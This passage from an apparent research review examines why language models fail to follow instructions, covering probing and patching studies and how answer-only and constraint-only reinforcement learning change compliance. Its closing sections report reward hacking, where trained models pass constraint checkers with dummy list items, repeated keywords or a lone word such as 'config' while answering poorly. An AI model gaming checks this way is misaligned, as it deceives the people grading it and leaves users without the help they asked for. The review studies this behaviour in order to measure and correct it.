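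The variation between wordings is more useful for telling inability from disregard. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9B model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47.46 points over three wordings. A standard deviation that large means the highest and lowest rates were at least 80 points apart, so under one wording the model failed less than 20% of the time. Guessing between two labels would fail 50% of the time. The model could therefore reverse a sentiment, and inability doesn't explain why it failed so often under another wording.

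Inability may still explain why the smallest models fail. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' thinking mode, read most answers from the scores of the first token, and told the models not to explain their arithmetic. A model had to find the right answer and then give a different one without a chain of thought, and some small models may be unable to do both at once. A good control would be an equally long problem with no conflict, such as asking how many pencils Mia's sister has if she has twice as many as Mia. If a model can solve that but returns 69 when told to double the answer, habit is the likelier cause. Farajidizaji and Raina didn't include such a control, and they acknowledge that their metrics don't show why models fail.

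The failure rate also counts only returns to the normal answer, so it misses other errors, such as answering 140 instead of 138 for Mia's pencils. All the results come from one model family, which makes the comparison between sizes cleaner but leaves out any effect of different training.

### Instructions that contradict the training examples

Habits may be to blame, and *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to the example responses that people write for supervised fine-tuning. Annotators follow an idealised standard, in which answers are correct, advice comes in bullet points and code has comments. A model trained on such examples may learn to write that way whatever the prompt asks for, a tendency the researchers call cognitive inertia.

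The test uses instructions that each contradict a common convention in fine-tuning data. In one prompt, the model must give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or paragraph breaks. In another, it must answer exactly five of ten easy questions correctly. A third supplies a passage that says H.G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the model must name the author according to the passage. The test has 1,012 prompts of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese, and language models judge the responses.

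The best model on the English half, o3-high, scored 75.66. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval among the models compared, but scored 40.28 here, far down the ranking. These models are from 2025 and the scores are out of date, but newer models still have the problem. *MultiVerse* (November 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, includes tasks where instructions go against a model's default behaviour. In 30.6% of the failed attempts on its instruction-following tasks, the model passed every check on the outcome and the final response but violated an instruction.

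Low scores on unusual instructions fit the annotation explanation but can't establish it, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare models trained with and without the conventional examples. The results also vary a lot between conventions. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored 85.37 on writing code without comments and 21.86 on giving deliberately wrong answers, although comments and correct answers are both standard in training data. Perhaps users ask for uncommented code often enough for the data to cover it.

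Not all of the eight types test obedience. In "Question Correction", the model gets a multiple-choice question with no correct option and is supposed to point this out. On one such question, Claude 4 Opus calculated that an empty cup weighs 75 grams, noticed that 75 wasn't among the options, and chose 45. The model had the knowledge it needed, but the prompt contained no instruction to reject all the options.

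Repeated sampling gives some evidence that inability isn't the main difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues took the best of 32 responses to each prompt, four of the five models they tested approached or passed a score of 90. However, taking the best of 32 rewards luck, because a model told to get exactly five answers right will sometimes do so by accident. Some failures also look like a lack of skill. When asked for one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third, Claude 4 Opus put four in the third, so it had clearly processed the instruction but miscounted.

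The habit explanation makes a more specific prediction, which is that a model should break a constraint more often when the forbidden response is the one it would normally give. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that each call for one word, such as "The capital of France is". He first measured $P_0$, the probability that the model gives the expected word when nothing forbids it. He then banned that word and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The model used the banned word in 5% of samples where $P_0$ was below 0.2, and in 44% where it was 0.8 or higher. The fitted curve is

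$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)}}.$$

The averages follow the prediction well, though individual prompts vary widely around the curve. However, Rana selected prompts with one clear answer, and the response had to be a single word. Where $P_0$ is close to 1, there may be no good substitute for that answer, as with Paris. Some of the rise in violations could therefore come from the model having no other suitable word to write.

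### Looking for the instruction inside the model

Researchers can also look for the instruction in a model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a prompt. A common tool is the *probe*, a simple classifier that uses activations to predict a fact about the prompt, such as whether it contains a ban on commas. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the activations contain that information.

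A model's activations may contain information about an instruction without the model using it. The activations hold traces of almost everything in the prompt, and the researcher trains a probe to pick out one of them. The model's later layers have had no such training and may respond to something else. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In *activation patching*, the researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another. In *steering*, the researcher adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations while the model writes.

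A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to avoid five ingredients when writing about dishes. A probe predicted which ingredients the model would avoid only 6.4 points better than a baseline based only on how often the model avoided each one, and the probe beat that baseline for only two of the five. Asking the model about its constraints isn't a reliable test either. Fine-tuning raised compliance from 4% to 90%, but the model's score for listing its own constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

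There is fairly good evidence that models represent what the prompt tells them to do. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models the same word with different instructions, such as to state an adjective's antonym or its comparative form. A probe distinguished the instructions with over 98% accuracy from the activations at the end of the instruction, before the model had read the word. Copying those activations into a run without the instruction moved the right answer up the model's ranking of next tokens.

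The probe worked on both pretrained-only and instruction-tuned models. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that these representations select which later computations take place only after instruction tuning. If so, a pretrained model can represent an instruction and still make poor use of it. They traced those computations only in models with 1 billion parameters. Their instructions also define the request, so instructions that constrain the response might work differently.

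Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) studied constraints, including ones on format, in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*. They computed the average difference between a model's activations with and without an instruction, then added that difference to the activations while the model responded to new prompts. When the prompt didn't state the constraint, this steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. The 10% came from responses that happened to comply, such as a sentence that had no commas anyway. When the prompt stated the constraint, steering improved compliance in two of the four models.

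That second result suggests that the model represented the instruction, but too weakly to follow it. However, the added numbers come from other prompts, so they could equally have supplied information that the model had failed to extract from this prompt. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the representation in the failed responses before steering them.

Rana compared failures with successes among prompts where $P_0$ was at least 0.8. The ban lowered the probability of the forbidden word by an average of 0.90 when the model complied and by 0.19 when it didn't. Part of this gap is inevitable, because a failure is by definition a case where the word stayed probable. But the ban had some effect even in the failures, so the model hadn't simply missed it.

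In 40% of the failures, the ban reduced the forbidden word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the word. In 33%, the ban made little difference, and in the other 27% it made the word more probable, perhaps because naming a word primes the model to use it. The model gave the ban nearly the same attention in failures and successes. The two differed in the last few layers, and patching confirmed that those layers carry the ban's effect. When Rana replaced their activations with ones from a run without the ban, the forbidden word became more probable in the successes and less probable in the failures.

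*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) makes the most direct claim that models know a constraint without using it. Its constraints are unstated facts about a situation. For example, when the question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, the short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. For each of 100 scenarios, Li and colleagues also wrote a version in which the constraint doesn't apply and one that states it outright.

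A probe's accuracy at detecting whether the constraint applied was 94.5% in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. The strength of its signal correlated only weakly with how much the model preferred the right answer (0.125 and 0.224). Li and colleagues then patched in activations from the version that states the constraint. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one by 6.4 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 590. The same patch changed the log-odds by only 0.84 where the constraint didn't apply, so it wasn't just forcing the cautious answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch changed the log-odds by only −0.07, even though the probe had worked well at the same layer.

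GPT-OSS-20B clearly shows why decoding a constraint from a model isn't evidence that the model uses it. It is weaker evidence that the model knew the constraint, because the scenarios with and without it are worded differently, and a probe could detect that difference even if the model had drawn no conclusion from it. Li and colleagues patched one layer at a time, and note that patching several might have worked. Their results also concern what a model infers about the world, which is closer to answering correctly than to obeying an explicit instruction.

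The same study shows that a model's default can lead to right answers as well as wrong ones. Llama-4 gave the right answer in 79.2% of the original scenarios but in only 50.5% of those where the constraint didn't apply. Some of its correct answers probably came from a general preference for the cautious option. Without control scenarios where the constraint doesn't apply, researchers may mistake a default that happens to suit the constraint for compliance.

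An instruction can also fail to take effect at more than one point in the network. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights (the values fixed by training) of individual components from an instruction-tuned model into its pretrained version to see which ones restored the internal signal for an instruction. They copied weights rather than activations because a component with important activations may only be relaying a signal from elsewhere. Their results suggest that early layers produce the signal, middle layers gather and route it, and later layers turn it into text. A probe that finds the signal in the middle layers would not reveal a failure in the later ones.

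### One ability or two

Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that task competence and instruction following are distinct abilities, and their small models show that one can be present without the other. The two may still be related. A child may be able to add but not yet multiply, and both skills will probably improve with more mathematics. Similarly, overriding a habit may be a skill that develops after the ability to solve the task and grows with general capability. A competent but disobedient model would then be at an intermediate stage of development.

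The fall in failure rates from 0.8B to 27B supports this objection, and so does earlier work. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models with prompts containing examples with flipped labels, such as positive reviews labeled "negative" and negative reviews labeled "positive". Only large models adopted the flipped labels for new items. The flipped examples at most reduced the GPT-3 models to guessing.

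*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an override rate of exactly zero for small models, but this adds no support because the rate would be zero for any model. It counts only predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no prediction can match both. The share of predictions that matched the flipped labels is more informative. It was 51.6% and 52.6% on two sentiment datasets, about what guessing would give.

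General capability can't be the whole explanation, because training also matters. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction tuning had reduced models' ability to follow flipped labels. Further training on examples with arbitrary symbols in place of meaningful labels restored that ability, with no change in model size. Instruction tuning is supposed to make models more obedient, but here it strengthened a habit that models had to override to follow the prompt.

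Skill at classifying sentiment also explains little of why the larger model obeyed more often. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 0.8B model already classified 93.40% of texts correctly and the 27B model 99.49%, while the failure rate fell from 97.67% to 2.38%.

The evidence supports measuring competence and obedience separately, but it doesn't show that they are independent abilities. The improvement with size also doesn't show whether the remaining failures would ever disappear.

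## Training that rewards only the final answer

Math-RLVR rewards a response for its final answer and almost nothing else, so a model can earn the full reward while breaking every constraint in the prompt. One explanation of poor compliance starts from this fact. It has three premises:

1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. Training makes a trait more common only to the extent that responses with that trait earn more reward.
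3. Compliant responses earn about as much reward as non-compliant ones, or less.

If all three are true, training leaves compliance unchanged where compliant responses earn the same reward, and lowers it where they earn less.

This kind of training is designed to reward almost only the final answer, although developers do add small rewards or penalties for form. Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Magistral*, penalised overlong responses when they trained a reasoning model at the French company Mistral. Rewards and penalties for form can also hinder training. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied reinforcement learning to ten pretrained models and found that a strict rule about boxing the answer held back models that were weak at following formats. In their main runs, they gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format.

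### How training changes a trait it doesn't reward

Suppose training turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into

$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z_\eta(x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\eta$ is the strength of training, and $Z_\eta(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Every response keeps its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. This is the exact optimum when training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

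Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the response complies and 0 if it doesn't. The derivative of $\log \pi_\eta$ with respect to $\eta$ is $r - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r]$, so the average of $g$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[g] = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g\,(r - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(g, r).$$

The rate of change of any bounded trait, including compliance, equals the trait's covariance with the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this relationship in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why training on human preferences can make models agree more with users' false beliefs. In their experiments, where the reward was a learned model of human preferences, the gap in reward between agreeing and correcting responses predicted which way the models' behaviour changed.

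With a pass-or-fail reward, the effect has a simple form at any strength of training. With $c$, $f$ and $j$ again the correct, compliant and joint rates, here for the starting model on one prompt, compliance after training is

$$f_\eta = f + \frac{(e^\eta - 1)(j - cf)}{1 + (e^\eta - 1)\,c}.$$

As $\eta$ grows, this approaches $j/c$, the compliance rate among correct responses before training. Training removes wrong responses without changing the mix of correct ones. If 30% of a model's correct answers to the pencil problem avoid commas, rewarding only the final answer moves its compliance towards 30% but not past it.

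The numerator can also be written as

$$j - cf = f(1-f)\,\big[P(\text{correct} \mid \text{compliant}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{non-compliant})\big].$$

The factor $f(1-f)$ is zero for a constraint that the model always obeys or never obeys, so reweighting can't change compliance in either case.

The same calculation works for one group of sampled responses. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a prompt and four are correct. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives correct responses an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The sum of the compliant responses' advantages is the net push toward or away from compliance.

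| Compliant among 4 correct | Compliant among 4 wrong | Net push on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

Half the responses in each group comply. Under the idealised formula, unlimited training would leave compliance at 50% in the group with a push of 0 and lower it to 25% in the group with a push of −2.

Advantages compare responses to the same prompt, so the relevant covariance between compliance and reward is the one within each problem. The near-zero $\varphi$ for Qwen3-8B-Base on MathIF pools all the problems, so it can't confirm that compliance and reward are unrelated within a problem. The premise that compliant responses earn no more reward than noncompliant ones is plausible, but nobody in these studies has measured it directly.

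### Shared parameters

The formula treats each prompt as having its own distribution, which training can adjust without affecting any other prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. For a small step of gradient ascent with step size $\varepsilon$, the change in compliance is approximately

$$\Delta F \approx \varepsilon\, \nabla_\theta J \cdot \nabla_\theta F,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ is the average reward on the training problems and $F$ is the compliance rate on the prompts of interest. This product can be positive or negative even if compliance and reward have zero covariance on every prompt.

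Math-RLVR affects instruction following mostly through shared parameters. Its training problems contain no constraints except that the answer must be boxed, so there is almost no compliance to reward or punish. Any effect on whether the model obeys a ban on commas therefore comes from changes in habits that carry over to other prompts. If long derivations full of commas are more often correct, training makes them more common, and the model may then write them even when a prompt bans commas. Training could equally strengthen a useful habit, such as reading the whole prompt before answering.

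*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* provides direct evidence of this carry-over. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B-Base's next-token probabilities on IFEval prompts, which were not used in training, before and after Math-RLVR. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.693. It averaged 0.139 at the first token of the response and less than 0.002 in the long stretch between the 63rd token and the last few. Training on mathematics had mainly changed how the model began its responses to unrelated requests.

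Covariance formulas may also not predict real training runs well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a related formula, in which the covariance between token probabilities and advantages determines how the spread of the model's output distribution changes at each step. The predicted and measured changes were generally only weakly correlated. The researchers suspect this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while practitioners use a different optimiser.

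### Four ways to train for mathematics

Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and measured compliance on MathIF before and after. They started from about 40,000 problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they had a stronger model, QwQ-32B, write long solutions, and kept the roughly 18,000 that reached the right answer within 8,192 tokens. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct final answers. One variant added 0.1 to the reward if the response included the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. Each cell below gives full compliance on MathIF, then average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, both in percent.

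| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 / 1.21 | 15.95 / 13.59 | 9.28 / 18.91 | 9.76 / 20.68 |
| SFT | 7.86 / 4.20 | 7.86 / 23.10 | 7.86 / 14.39 | 8.09 / 29.11 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.86 / 12.54 | 7.62 / 32.82 | 7.14 / 24.71 | 8.57 / 40.65 |
| RL alone | 9.52 / 14.58 | 10.48 / 28.39 | 8.33 / 24.88 | 7.85 / 32.61 |
| RL with format reward | 10.95 / 11.17 | 14.52 / 24.80 | 7.62 / 23.95 | 7.86 / 32.66 |

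Fu and colleagues describe a slight but consistent drop in compliance. Fifteen of the 16 trained versions did score below their starting model, but most of the drops are too small to tell from chance. With 420 prompts and a rate near 10%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 420} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points if their errors are independent, so a drop of less than 4 points could easily be luck. Only three drops are larger than that, all for Qwen2.5-7B. When the other three models' scores fell, they fell by 2 to 9 prompts out of 420. The fact that most scores moved in the same direction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each starting score is the baseline for four comparisons, and one that was high by luck would produce four drops.

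For Qwen2.5-7B, the decline in instruction following is probably real. The model followed every constraint on 67 prompts before training, 33 after supervised fine-tuning and 44 after reinforcement learning alone.

Adding reinforcement learning after SFT tests the effect of the answer reward fairly well, because both versions had the same fine-tuning. Averaged over the four models, it raised mathematics accuracy from 17.7% to 27.7%, while compliance went from 7.9% to 7.8%. We would expect this if compliance and reward are unrelated, but compliance was already so low that it had little room to fall.

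The format reward is harder to interpret. With it, Qwen2.5-7B gave 17 more compliant responses than with reinforcement learning alone, but its accuracy was 3.6 points lower. The reward didn't help either of the Qwen2.5-Math models, and it didn't check any of MathIF's constraints.

### Imitation seems to do more harm than the answer reward

Fu and colleagues found that compliance fell by an average of 3.3 points after SFT and 2.2 after reinforcement learning alone. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a much larger difference. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in three ways: reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on, and SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B with thinking mode off.

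| Version | Mathematics average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 69.2 |
| RL on correct answers | 53.8 | 70.0 |
| SFT, thinking on | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| SFT, thinking off | 32.3 | 41.4 |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the mathematics score with no loss on IFEval. Both fine-tuned versions lost more than 26 points on IFEval, far more than chance could explain with 541 prompts. The loss had little to do with how much mathematics the model learned. The version trained with thinking off gained only 4.6 points in mathematics but lost slightly more on IFEval than the version that gained 22.1.

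A likely reason is that SFT trains the model to imitate another model's wording, whether or not that wording matters to the answer, whereas reinforcement learning only reweights the model's own responses. Huan and colleagues found that token probabilities moved much less under reinforcement learning. Their measure of how far the model's internal activations shifted fits this explanation less well. On non-reasoning tasks, the shift was nearly the same for reinforcement learning (36.9) and SFT with thinking on (38.2), even though their IFEval scores differed by 28 points.

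Some of the loss may also come from a more general breakdown. On HaluEval, a test of recognising false statements, the fine-tuned versions scored 2.3 and 3.3, down from 35.7 before training. Scores that low suggest the models had stopped answering in a form the scoring program could read.

Answer-focused reinforcement learning can also leave instruction following intact at the scale at which companies train models. Rastogi and colleagues trained Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3, an instruction-tuned model, using reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems and no supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, while the score on an internal version of IFEval, which tests instruction following, went from 86.8% to 87.4%.

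Zeng and colleagues report significant gains on IFEval after training on only about 8,000 mathematics problems. Their example responses suggest why. Before training, DeepSeek-Math-7B responded to a geometry problem by saying it didn't understand the question, and some pretrained models didn't stop writing when they should have. Such responses earn no reward, so training on answers makes them rarer, and a model that addresses the request and then stops will also satisfy more constraints. Compliance and reward therefore have a positive covariance here. A model that has already learned to answer requests has less to gain from this training.

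### Mathematics problems and other requests

The next table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points, after reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers, without prior SFT on reasoning. The figures for IFEval and IFBench from *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* are changes in pass@1, the average success rate of one sampled response.

| Starting model | Source | IFEval | IFBench | MathIF | ReasonIF |
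|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Huan and colleagues | +0.8 | | | |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Rastogi and colleagues | +0.6 | | | |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* | +6.5 | +3.2 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* | +7.9 | +1.6 | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fu and colleagues | | | −1.9 | |
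| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fu and colleagues | | | −1.0 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fu and colleagues | | | −5.5 | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Fu and colleagues | | | −0.5 | |

Scores rose in every case on IFEval and IFBench but fell in five of the six cases on MathIF and ReasonIF. Most of those drops were tiny. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 7.9 points on IFEval in one study and lost 1.9 on MathIF in another.

The difference could arise because training on mathematics strengthens a habitual way of answering problems with definite answers. MathIF and ReasonIF attach constraints to such problems, mostly mathematical ones. IFEval's prompts are mostly requests for writing, where the habit matters less and general improvement at answering requests can help. But the studies also differ in their training data and length of training. A better test would attach the same constraints to mathematics problems and writing requests,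 and measure how well the model follows them on each before and after a single Math-RLVR run.

The results so far fit the claim that rewarding only the final answer does little to teach a model to obey constraints while it solves problems. They contradict the stronger claim that this reward steadily reduces compliance.

### Higher average success on fewer prompts

*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* reports that Math-RLVR raised average compliance (pass@1) but lowered best@32 for both models on both benchmarks. Best@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled responses satisfied every constraint.

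| Model and benchmark | Change in pass@1 | Change in best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Training can raise the average success rate while lowering best@32, the chance that at least one of 32 responses to a prompt complies. If each response complies with probability $p$, that chance is $1 - (1-p)^{32}$, which rises steeply as $p$ increases from 0. Suppose two prompts each have $p = 0.1$. The average success rate is 10%, and best@32 is about 97%. If training moves one prompt to $p = 0.3$ and the other to $p = 0$, the average rises to 15%, but best@32 falls to about 50%.

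Something similar happened in the experiment, where the researchers sorted prompts by whether none, some or all of the 32 responses complied. After Math-RLVR, some prompts had moved from the middle group to always passing, and others to always failing. On IFEval with Qwen3-8B-Base, the share of prompts with any compliant response fell by 9.8 points, or about 53 prompts.

The change in how responses begin may be responsible. If a model puts most of its probability on one opening, its 32 responses to a prompt will be more alike and will tend to pass or fail together. Some constraints also depend on the opening itself, such as a requirement to repeat the request first. The researchers tested whether forcing different openings affected success on mathematics, but they didn't do the same for compliance, so this explanation is still a guess.

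They also trained each model only once with each verifier. They sampled at the same temperature before and after training. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and a higher one might bring back some of the missing successes. A person who asks for one response is still better off on average after Math-RLVR, but a developer who plans to reward compliance next has fewer successes to reinforce.

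Answer-based training doesn't always narrow what a model can do on the task it rewards. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of competition problems Mistral-Small-24B solved rose by 13 to 30 points after training, even when the model had up to 128 attempts at each problem. The loss on IFEval was on responses that were not checked for the reward.

### Instructions about the chain of thought

The argument can also be tested on the chain of thought, because a reward for the final answer places almost no constraint on how the reasoning is worded. If models disobey instructions because training neglects obedience, they should disobey more in their reasoning than in the response that follows it.

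*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction following in six open reasoning models, using 300 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. Each problem included one of six kinds of instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use the JSON data format, write only in capitals, or avoid commas. In one condition, the instruction applied to the chain of thought. In the other, the model had to write out its reasoning in the main response and follow the same instruction there.

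The models followed instructions 15.6% of the time on average in the chain of thought and 57.3% in the main response. Even the best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, followed them 25.0% of the time in the chain of thought, compared with 78.7% in the main response. When told to add 10 and 5 using fewer than five words of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 began, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words". It had clearly processed the instruction, but this opening sentence was already over the word limit.

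Models would probably have met some of these instructions without being told to. No model followed the instructions to use JSON or capitals, while every model scored above 27% on the language instructions and DeepSeek-R1 followed all of them. But 14 of the 52 language prompts (27%) asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 27%. Kwon and colleagues also set the word limit so that a model would meet it about 20% of the time even if it ignored the limit.

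Kwon and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from training pipelines that use verifiable rewards on a large scale but put little emphasis on the wording of the reasoning. To improve compliance, they rewrote GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning to follow instructions and fine-tuned the model on 238 examples. Compliance in the chain of thought rose from 0.11 to 0.27. It rose from 0 to 0.35 for instructions to use capitals and from 0 to 0.09 for instructions to use JSON. With another 715 examples, overall compliance reached 0.44.

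The model probably had much of the required ability already, since so little data is unlikely to have taught it what capital letters are. Rewards alone couldn't have produced the improvement, because a reward can only reinforce responses that the model samples, and GPT-OSS-20B never sampled reasoning in capitals until it had examples to imitate.

### Whether neglect is the only explanation

Kwon and colleagues found that, across five datasets, models obeyed instructions about their reasoning more often where they were more accurate. The correlation averaged 0.78 over the six models, though each model's correlation was calculated from only five data points. It stayed positive after they controlled for the length of the reasoning. Neglect doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a model that simply ignored such instructions would ignore them equally on easy and hard problems. Hard problems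 may leave a model less capacity to monitor its wording, or may make it rely more on trained habits of reasoning.

Obeying instructions may also interfere with reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73 after the 238 examples and to 0.68 after the longer fine-tuning. The smaller drop is only about 12 problems and could be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't. Kwon and colleagues blame overfitting, because the training prompts came from a different source than the test problems. The model may also reason less well in JSON or under a tight word limit. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with the original reasoning would help to separate the two explanations.

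The comparison with the main response has a similar weakness. GPT-OSS-120B wrote its reasoning in JSON 75% of the time when the instruction applied to the main response, so it can produce the format. But by then it had already worked on the problem in its chain of thought and only had to present a solution, which may be easier than finding one while writing JSON.

Some failures may come from the prompt's wording. The instruction was to format "your reasoning" according to a rule, and a model could take "your reasoning" to mean the explanation that the user reads. Pointing out the failure and asking again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points, but every model stayed below 45%. Compliance with word limits improved most, partly because the models reasoned less on the second attempt.

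Rewards for final answers also can't be the direct cause in every model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the six, was trained by supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, with no reinforcement learning for reasoning. If such rewards led it to neglect instructions, they did so only indirectly, by shaping the text it learned to imitate.

The best evidence on whether models disobey because training never rewarded compliance comes from Qwen3-8B-Base. Its compliance on ReasonIF barely changed after Math-RLVR, so rewarding answers didn't destroy an existing ability to control the wording of the reasoning. IF-RLVR raised compliance by about 15 points, even though it used different training prompts, so a good part of the disobedience comes from never rewarding compliance. After IF-RLVR, the model still broke the constraint in about six of every ten responses.

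## Training that rewards only the constraints

IF-RLVR trained Qwen3-8B-Base to follow constraints that it still ignored after Math-RLVR, but the IF-RLVR verifier doesn't check whether the answer is correct. For the pencil prompt, three bullet points that each contain only the word "pencils" would earn the full reward because there are exactly three of them and they have no commas, even though they don't give the number of pencils Mia has left. If a model samples such responses, training makes them more likely. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward without doing more of what its developers wanted.

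### Shortcuts that pass the checks

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes four shortcuts in models trained on constraint rewards. A model asked for a blog title in double angle brackets may write the word "title" in the brackets and stop. It may also fill a list with dummy items, repeat a letter until it reaches a required count, or copy section markers with nothing between them. To count these shortcuts, the researchers wrote trap instructions that invite them, and kept the traps out of the reward so that the model couldn't learn to evade them. The model took a shortcut on 14.53% of the traps. When the reward also required another language model to agree that the response fulfilled the user's intent, the rate fell to 7.60%. Both figures cover only shortcuts the researchers anticipated.

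Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example. The prompt was a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response had to contain at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and four other keywords. Their trained model filled its response with the five required words, repeated in bold.

### Frontier models with high compliance and poor answers

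Yoon and colleagues looked for the same problem in current frontier models. They used a program to measure compliance on IFBench, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how well each response answered the request, from 1 to 10. Given one request without a constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation that the judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this full credit and the judges gave it 2.00. A full explanation can easily contain five numbers, so the constraint didn't force such a poor answer.

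Models that complied more with constraints tended to give worse responses. All the models tested with and without constraints answered well without them, and adding constraints lowered quality most in the models that complied most.

Some of this pattern would appear even without reward hacking. One IFBench constraint allows only words with a prime number of letters, and a model that ignores it can write a normal answer without losing quality. Two of the 58 constraint types forbid an answer, for example by requiring the model to repeat the request with its first word changed. A response that obeyed either of these would get a low rating, although two types are probably too few to explain much of the trend.

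Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after the final RLVR stage. In all three pairs, the later version complied more and answered less well. But that stage also trained the models on other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

Ettinger and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off while developing Olmo 3. When they used reinforcement learning on IFEval-style data alone, higher IFEval scores went with lower scores on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers to everyday requests. Training on a mixture of tasks gave similar IFEval scores and kept AlpacaEval scores high. AlpacaEval mostly tests requests without added constraints, so mixed training may preserve the quality of ordinary answers while constrained ones still get worse. That could explain the apparent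 conflict with the later finding about Olmo 3.

### Training on constraints alone

To isolate the constraint reward, Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints. The configurations were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a chain of thought, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They trained each configuration once with IF-RLVR and once with CALIF, their corrected reward. The table gives IFBench averages over the five configurations.

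| Version | Compliance (%) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

IF-RLVR lowered quality in every configuration. In one example, the model had to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before IF-RLVR, it wrote a short explanation that satisfied the constraint and got a rating of 7. After IF-RLVR, it wrote only the word "config", which also satisfied the constraint but got a rating of 1.

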